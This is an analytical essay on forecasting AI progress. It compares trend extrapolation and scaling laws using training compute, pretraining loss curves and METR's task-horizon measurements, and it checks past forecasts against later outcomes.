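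Forecasts of cost have held up better than forecasts of quantity. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used methods backtested on more than 50 technologies, and note that most energy models had overestimated the cost of renewables. This overestimation persists, with 85 per cent of the solar costs in scenarios from a database built for the UN's climate panel lying above the median forecast in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026).

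The slowdown in installations will also make the predictions of Moore's law and Wright's law diverge. The IEA forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That would raise the total from roughly 2,850 GW to 6,450 GW, a little over one doubling in six years. If module prices fall by 20 per cent per doubling, a commonly cited rate, Wright's law predicts a drop of about 23 per cent by the end of 2031. Moore's law, with prices falling 10 per cent a year, predicts a drop of about 45 per cent.

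### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (corrected from 3.5 months in the original version). It rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI argued that it was worth preparing for what would happen if the trend continued.

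The AI compute trend would probably have passed a holdout test in 2018. Its 300,000-fold growth is about 18 doublings. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counts around ten between 2015 and 2018, which leaves about eight from late 2012 to the start of 2015. An analyst who fitted the earlier period would have found a doubling time of about 3.5 months and correctly predicted about ten doublings over the next three years. In 2018, Lindy's law would have given the trend a better than even chance of lasting three more years.

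Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training run grew by less than one doubling in the three years after 2018. The trend had implied more than ten doublings, so the forecast was too high by a factor of more than 700. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly reported that one of the largest models released in 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 model. That is only twice the multiple OpenAI had reported in 2018.

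Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had noisier progress, with $s$ equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. Training compute grew much faster than anything in their data and is not a cost, so applying their relation to it is a stretch. If the relation did hold, $s$ would be about 2.7 doublings a year, and a three-year forecast based on five past changes would typically miss by about 6 doublings. The actual miss of nearly 10 would then be only moderately unusual. Allowing for a typical miss in either direction, a forecast made in 2018 would have put the largest run in 2021 at about 25 to 90,000 times the compute of the largest run at the time.

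A cost estimate could have ruled out the upper part of that range. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out within weeks that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. A 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by 11.5 every year. If the price of computing halves every two years, spending on the largest run must rise about eightfold a year. Starting from $10 million in 2018, the largest run would cost $5.5 billion in 2021, $45 billion in 2022, and more than the 2018 GDP of the United States by 2025.

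### Which models count

OpenAI's chart showed a selection of results. According to its caption, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, they were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were documented well enough to estimate that compute. Each condition is sensible, but together they leave a lot of room for judgement. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published a much larger collection of models and found slower growth.

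| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 200,000 times |
| Ordinary models in Sevilla's collection, to 2022 | 5.7 months | about 1,500 times |
| The very largest models in it, 2015–2022 | about 10 months | about 64 times |

Training compute grew most slowly among the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues found that from late 2015 a few companies began training models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. OpenAI's series began with ordinary models and ended with these much larger ones. A line through the whole series is steeper than the growth within either group because it counts the move from one group to the other as growth. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that either the longer period or the separation of the largest models was enough to explain the difference between their result and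 OpenAI's.

Epoch AI extended the analysis to 2024 and estimated that the compute of frontier models, the largest of their time, had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Growth therefore remained very fast, though slower, after the 3.4-month trend broke. Someone who had extrapolated from a broad collection of models in 2018 would have predicted this growth much more accurately than someone who used OpenAI's selection.

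### When developers stop publishing the figures

All these estimates depend on knowing how much compute each model used. The largest developers now rarely publish this, so outsiders infer it from chip counts, training times, prices and performance, and they can be far off.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI had estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Growth of four to five times a year from that level would have put the frontier at 1.3 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by March 2026. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a thirteenth of what that trend implied, though some of them were among the strongest models available.

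This is consistent with a March 2025 report by the AI blogger Willison (2025) that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 an hour for a leading chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed, $40 million buys about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If this estimate is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about three and a half times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

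McCandlish's statement weakens estimates for individual models more than it weakens the trend in the largest runs. It covers most of Anthropic's released models, so the exceptions could include the biggest, and other developers may have trained larger ones. But it undermines the common assumption that a model with better scores must have used more compute. An analyst who fills gaps in the data using this assumption, or by reading values off the existing trend line, should not use those values in a holdout test. The trend line would predict them well because the analyst used it, or something close to it, to produce them.

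### Chips, power and money

For all the uncertainty, a forecaster of training compute has an accounting identity, as demographers do:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{top speed per chip} \times \text{share of top speed achieved} \times \text{training time}.$$

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. A forecaster can look at factory output, orders and construction sites to judge whether anyone will have enough chips for the next point on the trend.

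Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. If the three had pooled 4 million for a single 90-day run, they could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations. A trend that starts at 10²⁶ and grows fivefold a year reaches that level in three years, and it can continue past that point only if the number or speed of chips keeps rising. Using a larger share of the world's chips would help only up to a point, since going from 4 million to all 16 million is just two doublings.

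Power sets another limit. With cooling and networking, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts. If compute grows fivefold a year, training time stays the same, and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, power demand grows about 3.6 times a year. After three years the largest run would draw more than 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Nobody can build that much supply in secret or in a few months, so a forecaster can check whether it is being built.

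Capability trends have no identity of this kind. Analysts can list what contributes to a benchmark score, such as compute, data and better algorithms, but they can't add up the contributions to get the score. They also can't observe next year's algorithmic ideas in advance, as they can data centers under construction. The nearest substitute is a fitted relation between compute and a model's loss, which covers only part of what makes a model capable.

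Checking inputs is better for ruling out forecasts than for predicting when a trend will end. Carey's arithmetic set an upper limit on how long the 3.4-month doubling could last, but that trend ended almost at once, years before anyone ran out of money. In January 2022, CSET made a similar argument based on training costs and chip supply, and suggested that a slowdown might already have begun. It was right that the old rate could not continue, but Epoch AI estimates that compute kept growing by a factor of four to five a year.

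## Do scaling laws earn more trust than trends over time?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's loss to its size, training data or training compute. The formula doesn't include the date, so it predicts the same loss for a given amount of compute whether the model is trained this year or in 2030. Researchers can also test it by experiment, which demographers and solar forecasters can't do with their forecasts.

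### The formula and its floor

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, teach it to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in the test text.

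In many experiments, loss has fallen roughly as a power of training compute $C$ towards a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}.$$

The floor, $L_\infty$, is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, because even a perfect predictor can't know for certain what a writer will put next. The constant $a$ sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and $b$ sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. For example, in a made-up law with a floor of 1, $a = 2$, $b = 0.1$ and compute measured in multiples of the smallest run, every tenfold increase in compute closes about a fifth of the remaining gap.

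To estimate such a law, a team fixes the training recipe (the model's architecture, the mix of training data and the settings of the training algorithm) and trains models at several scales. It then fits the curve to the smaller runs and holds out the larger ones.

Scaling experiments avoid much of the trouble with time series. Solar power has only one history, during which policy, prices and factories all changed, whereas a team running a scaling experiment decides what changes. If six runs leave the curve uncertain, the team can train six more, and it can train the held-out run now instead of waiting five years for the outcome. The relation could still break, but only because of something that happens at larger scale, and the team can look for that by training a larger run.

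Extrapolating far is still a problem, mainly because of the floor. Suppose the invented law is exactly true, and an analyst who doesn't know about the floor fits a plain power law to the four smallest runs.

| Compute | True loss | Fitted curve without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 (held out) | 1.80 | 1.74 |
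| 10 million (forecast) | 1.40 | 1.16 |

The curve is within 1 per cent of all four fitted runs. It misses the held-out run by 3 per cent, which an analyst might easily put down to noise. At 10,000 times the scale of the largest fitted run, it is 17 per cent too low.

### GPT-4's loss

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. According to its 2023 technical report, researchers fitted a power law to smaller models that used the same methodology, and the prediction was accurate. They measured loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which they had kept out of the training data. OpenAI said it made the prediction in advance, so this was a real-time forecast. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 10,000 is nearly six years of growth. Few forecasts of AI trends over time have been right that far out, and a small error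 in the curve's floor would have caused a visible miss.

Engineering explains some of the scaling law's predictive success. OpenAI's researchers had set out to build training software that behaved predictably across scales, so they had good reason to treat a small run that fell off the curve as a fault to fix. The law therefore describes a training recipe that people had adjusted until its results were regular. Companies also rarely publish runs that missed their predicted loss, and outsiders can't tell how many there have been.

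Loss is also easier to predict than ability. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI registered a forecast of its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and that forecast was accurate too. But OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the curve from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

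### Two teams, two rules

A scaling law can also accurately describe models trained with one recipe and still mislead people about how to design the next recipe. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which fitted loss with plain power laws over many orders of magnitude and used the fits to decide how to divide a compute budget. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so under a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Kaplan's team concluded that the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is the compute budget, so the number of training tokens grows as only $C^{0.27}$.

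Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, each as about $C^{0.5}$. The difference from the earlier result becomes large as compute budgets grow.

| Growth in compute | Parameters (2020 rule) | Tokens (2020 rule) | Parameters (2022 rule) | Tokens (2022 rule) |
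|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

One of Hoffmann's three methods fitted a formula with a floor, for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Training a model a quarter of that size on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same compute, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent.

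In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced its disagreement with Hoffmann's to three choices by Kaplan's team. The team had left out the computation in the last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model. It had also used a warm-up period that was too long for short runs, and had not retuned the training algorithm for each scale. After Porian's team corrected these, the 2020 method agreed with the 2022 rule. Hoffmann's team had suspected the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the model is adjusted at each stage of training. Kaplan's team had trained its models for the same 250,000 steps. A schedule that is too long for a run gives a worse loss than the run could have reached, so a study that doesn't match the schedule to the length of the run will undervalue training on more data. But Porian's team found that careful control of the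 learning rate didn't matter much.

More holdout runs on the 2020 recipe would not have exposed the error, because the curve described that recipe well and larger runs trained the same way would have fit it. The error was to treat settings that should have changed with scale as fixed.

### How fitting choices move the result

Scaling law fits also depend on researchers' choices. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI read the data points off Hoffmann's published plots and refitted the formula above. The original constants fitted the points poorly. The original uncertainty ranges were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and cut Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from about 0.06 to 0.03. It still supported the equal split that Hoffmann's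 other two methods had found.

*(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer, covered more than 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 described their results with a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. The survey's own experiments showed that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can change a paper's conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

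Most people care less about loss than about what a model can do, and predicting that takes a second step, from loss to a benchmark score. In late 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues made such predictions for two models using a "ladder" of small models that took 1 per cent of the compute. On four multiple-choice tests, their predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 study by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reanalysed existing data and found that scores followed a clean linear law in only 39 per cent of cases. Changing the text used to measure loss could change the trend.

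David Owen of Epoch AI came closest to expanding-window validation, with compute in place of time, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted curves to models below a compute cutoff, tested the curves on models above it, and compared the errors at different distances from the cutoff. When he extrapolated over a factor of ten in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of ten takes only about 17 months, so even a scaling law gives a rough forecast of any particular skill at quite a short range.

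### OpenAI's loss bends

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out code from its codebase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track.

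Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to these scores for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the bend and 17 per cent a year after it. The fitted line drops about 0.12 in the nine months after the bend, more than in the three to four years before it.

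A scaling law gives no reason to expect this. If compute grows at a steady rate and the recipe stays the same, the gap between loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so loss falls by less each year. In the invented law, if loss starts at 1.40 and compute grows fivefold a year, loss falls by 0.06 in the first year, 0.05 in the second and 0.04 in the third. To make loss fall seven times as fast on an unchanged curve, compute would have to start growing about 90,000-fold a year.

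The ratio of 7.1 is fragile because its denominator, the earlier slope, is very small. If another fit put that slope at 0.03, the ratio would be 5.2, and at 0.015 it would be 10.4. METR's own range is about four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two-segment fits also normally estimate the break date from the data, which makes the usual significance thresholds too lenient.

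The way loss was measured may have flattened the early part of the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for the new tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. This could matter a lot because loss is an average per token. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.50 on a file of 1,000 tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well, its loss rises to 0.56. That rise would cancel out two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

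Toby Ord suspects that the whole chart's shape is an artefact, and points out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is an artefact, but notes OpenAI's admission that the test set is small. Some evidence counts against the objection about code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the three sets of scores correlated strongly. This supports using code as a test in general, but gives less support for using one company's private codebase.

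### What made it bend?

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so the late gain from it that nostalgebraist suspects at Anthropic can't explain a bend in OpenAI's loss. Something changed in pretraining itself. OpenAI could have found better algorithms or data, AI agents could have sped up the research that finds them, or the company could have released several years of delayed work at once.

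The forum user gw (2026) argues for the last of these in *gw's Shortform* and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud then followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research arriving at once. GPT-6.2 came five or six months later. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to fix the problems, apply the accumulated research and enlarge the runs a few times with computing power it already had.

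The mechanism is plausible. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes it for a cap on loss. Developers under a cap would keep improving their algorithms without using the improvements, and could catch up very quickly once the cap was gone. A company that stalled for technical reasons would build up a similar backlog. The stall also appears in the data, since Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

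The explanations make different predictions, some of which outsiders could check.

| Explanation | Loss plotted against compute | OpenAI's loss in 2027 | Other developers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs after a stall, same recipe | New models lie on the old curve | Falls more slowly once compute has caught up | No bend |
| Backlog of human research | New models lie below the old curve | Returns to a slower pace | No bend |
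| Research sped up by AI | New models lie below the old curve | Keeps falling fast, or faster | Bends too |

Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the first column, because the chart's horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis. Readers could then tell a scale-up from a change of recipe almost at a glance.

There is some evidence for the last column. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in a post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so their levels aren't comparable, but the pattern favours gw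 because the bend is sharper at OpenAI, where progress had stalled. It doesn't rule out AI assistance, which would also produce some acceleration at both companies.

The expectations of Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also suggest that AI was not the main cause of a bend in February 2026, though it may have helped. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms is still to come, possibly as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

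### Why the capability index didn't bend

If loss began to fall seven times as fast, we might expect benchmark scores to rise faster too. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026.

Loss had already failed to track capability in an earlier case. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At the rate the ECI rose before reasoning models, that 22-point gain would have taken more than two and a half years. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accordingly treats loss as a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, but not of what reinforcement learning adds.

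On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation for the missing break, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use a long output, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Progress in the second skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let a model use its output tokens flexibly. The index could therefore grow steadily even if the gains came first from longer reasoning and later from better prediction, just as a series of S-curves can add up to a straight line.

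METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and the authors present this as a hypothesis. It requires that progress in using long outputs slowed at about the time that prediction sped up, which would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved people and chips from one to the other. If the hypothesis is right, a benchmark that gives models little room to use long outputs should follow loss more closely, so scores on it should have improved slowly until 2025 and should be speeding up now. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration in the reasoning era, may be such a benchmark, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools.

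Ivanov's data suggest how large the missing break should be. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, a formula based on loss and release date predicted ECI scores well. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the best open-weight models' annual gain of 13.3 points. So lower loss accounted for roughly half of the progress. If the same were true of OpenAI, and loss fell 7.1 times as fast while everything else continued as before, the index should have risen about $0.52 + 0.48 \times 7.1 \approx 3.9$ times as fast, which would be an obvious break.

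OpenAI's loss was almost flat before 2026, though, so lower loss probably accounted for much less than half of the company's earlier gains. If it accounted for a tenth, the ECI should have risen about 1.6 times as fast as before. The record scores are too few and too noisy to rule out that speedup after nine months, so the ECI's straight trend is weaker evidence against the bend in loss than it seems.

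### When the recipe changes

Researchers often describe a better recipe as a multiplier on compute. If the new recipe gets as much from one operation as the old one got from $e$ operations, the law becomes

$$L = L_\infty + a\,(e\,C)^{-b}.$$

Researchers can then use the old curve to measure how much a new recipe improves on the old one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the method with invented figures. A company trains its 2025 model with $10^{25}$ operations and its 2026 model with $3 \times 10^{25}$. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, matching the 2026 model with those algorithms would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the new algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.

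This depends on extending the old curve past its largest run, where the floor matters. The analyst in the first example, who fitted a curve without a floor, would estimate that the old recipe needs about 400,000 times the compute of the smallest run to reach a loss of 1.40. It would really need ten million times, so the analyst would underestimate the improvement from a new recipe by a factor of 24.

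The multiplier can also change with scale. In another of Davidson's invented cases, a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the model for each token, has the effect of 1.1 times as much compute at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as much at $10^{25}$. A fair comparison at constant compute would rerun the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget. They might then match what the 2025 algorithms do with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a gain of 2.5 instead of 3.

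A change of training data is even harder to measure, because it can alter what the loss means. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of public recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Since the training data varied, they couldn't fairly compare the models by their loss on a fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Over the period, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better model recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Those figures come from runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations, about two million times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so they may not hold for the largest models. They suggest that a law fitted to one year's data mix goes out of date mainly because data improves, which has nothing to do with compute.

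A team that keeps its recipe can therefore trust long extrapolations from a well-tested scaling law, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and can use small runs to decide whether a huge one is worth paying for. Forecasting the loss of the best model in 2028 also requires forecasting how much compute developers will use and how much their recipes will improve. Recipe improvement is a trend over time, with a short history and a possible break in February 2026. In the invented law, with loss at 1.40 and compute growing fivefold, loss falls by 0.08 in a year when recipes improve by a factor of 2, and by 0.15 in a year when they improve by a factor of 20. The law is exactly right in both cases, but it can't be used to predict how much recipes will improve.

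## How have forecasts from the task-horizon trend turned out?

A team can check a scaling law by training more models, but nobody can rerun the history of what the best AI models can do. The best-known trend in those abilities is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR published the trend in March 2025 and forecasters began extending it immediately, so there are now twenty months of real-time forecasts to compare with outcomes. The comparison is harder because METR has since changed its tasks and its fitting method.

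### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours, and 7 were eight-hour machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 were single-step questions that take up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

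Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where no usable time exists, an expert or a METR researcher estimates the length. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, typically eight, and METR fits a logistic curve to that model's successes and failures. In the form METR gives, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

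$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length $t$ at which $p$ is one half, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the March 2025 paper, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. With these values, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on ten-minute tasks and about 12 per cent of the time on eight-hour ones.

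After estimating each frontier model's horizon, METR separately fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first stage doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

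### A holdout test run backwards

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the task horizon had doubled about every seven months, possibly faster in 2024. Extending this trend, they forecast that AI models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

The early part of the trend line depended on the 66 very short questions. METR wrote them because the shortest HCAST tasks took about a minute and older models needed something easier. If those questions were unusually easy or hard for AI models, the slope could have been wrong, so Kwa and colleagues left them out and looked only at progress on the longer tasks from 2023 to 2025. The growth rate was within 11 per cent of the 2019–2025 rate.

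This backtest ran backwards in time, to test whether recent data would have led an analyst to the same long-run trend. It was only partly a holdout, because the 2019–2025 fit included the same recent models and longer tasks. It also compared two slopes without scoring any predictions. The result is decent evidence that the short questions hadn't created the trend, but very little evidence about whether the slope would last. Even the first conclusion is weakened by METR's later acknowledgment that the error bars are very wide without the short questions, so agreement to within 11 per cent must have been partly luck.

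By January 2026, a rougher version of the comparison that kept the short questions gave the opposite result. Growth since 2023 was 19 per cent faster than the long-run rate on METR's original tasks and 50 per cent faster on its revised ones.

### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

The first revisions came from outside METR. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then if developers successfully scaled up reinforcement learning, but the best model, GPT-5, had a horizon of 2.3 hours.

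METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR published a third version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

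| Published | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | Original | 4.4 months |
| January 2026 | 2019–2025 | Original | 6.4 months |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | Original | 5.4 months |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | Version 1.1 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | Original | 3.6 months |
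| January 2026 | From 2024 | Version 1.1 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | Third version | 3.6 months |

The January figures all came out on the same day. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.7 if it doubles every 6.4 months and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 2.9 months.

The plot METR first published showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes it as showing a doubling every four months, which would mean that the rate had hardly changed since.

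### The seven-month line against what happened

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the version 1.1 tasks. The next table extends that figure at the published rate of one doubling every seven months and compares the results with METR's later estimates.

| Model | Release | Seven-month line | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
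| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

All three of the trend line's forecasts were too low, by an average of 1.4 doublings, while a forecast of no change missed by an average of 2.6. The trend therefore passed by the standard of the worked example in the first section, because the horizon kept growing exponentially or faster, and the line predicted it much better than a plateau would have. But the slope was too shallow. Within a year of the last fitted point, the line was too low by a factor of nearly four, and all three forecasts fell below METR's intervals.

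Whether the forecasts fail also depends on which tasks are used to measure the models. On the original tasks, the same calculation gives 1.6 hours for GPT-5 and 2.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Both forecasts fall within METR's intervals for those tasks, which were 1.1 to 4.7 hours and 1.8 to 21 hours. When METR introduced version 1.1, it described growth over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. The seven-month line would have passed a check in December 2025 but failed one two months later on the new tasks.

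### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year, which she revisited in March. When she made them, the longest task horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

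Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. That was 1.3 doublings above the 5-hour model released two and a half months earlier. Measured in doublings, the horizon had covered more than half the distance to Cotra's median with almost eleven months left. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

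The old trend, extended from Opus 4.5's level, implied a time horizon of about 6.4 hours for a model released when Opus 4.6 was. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement didn't rule out that trend. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally and gave better reasons for revising the forecast. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and AI agents had already produced things like a C compiler that would take a person weeks or months.

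In the November update, Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 50 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January median would then be too low by a factor of two, and the March guess too high by about the same factor. A working week is a round figure from a new set of tasks, so I would treat this score as provisional.

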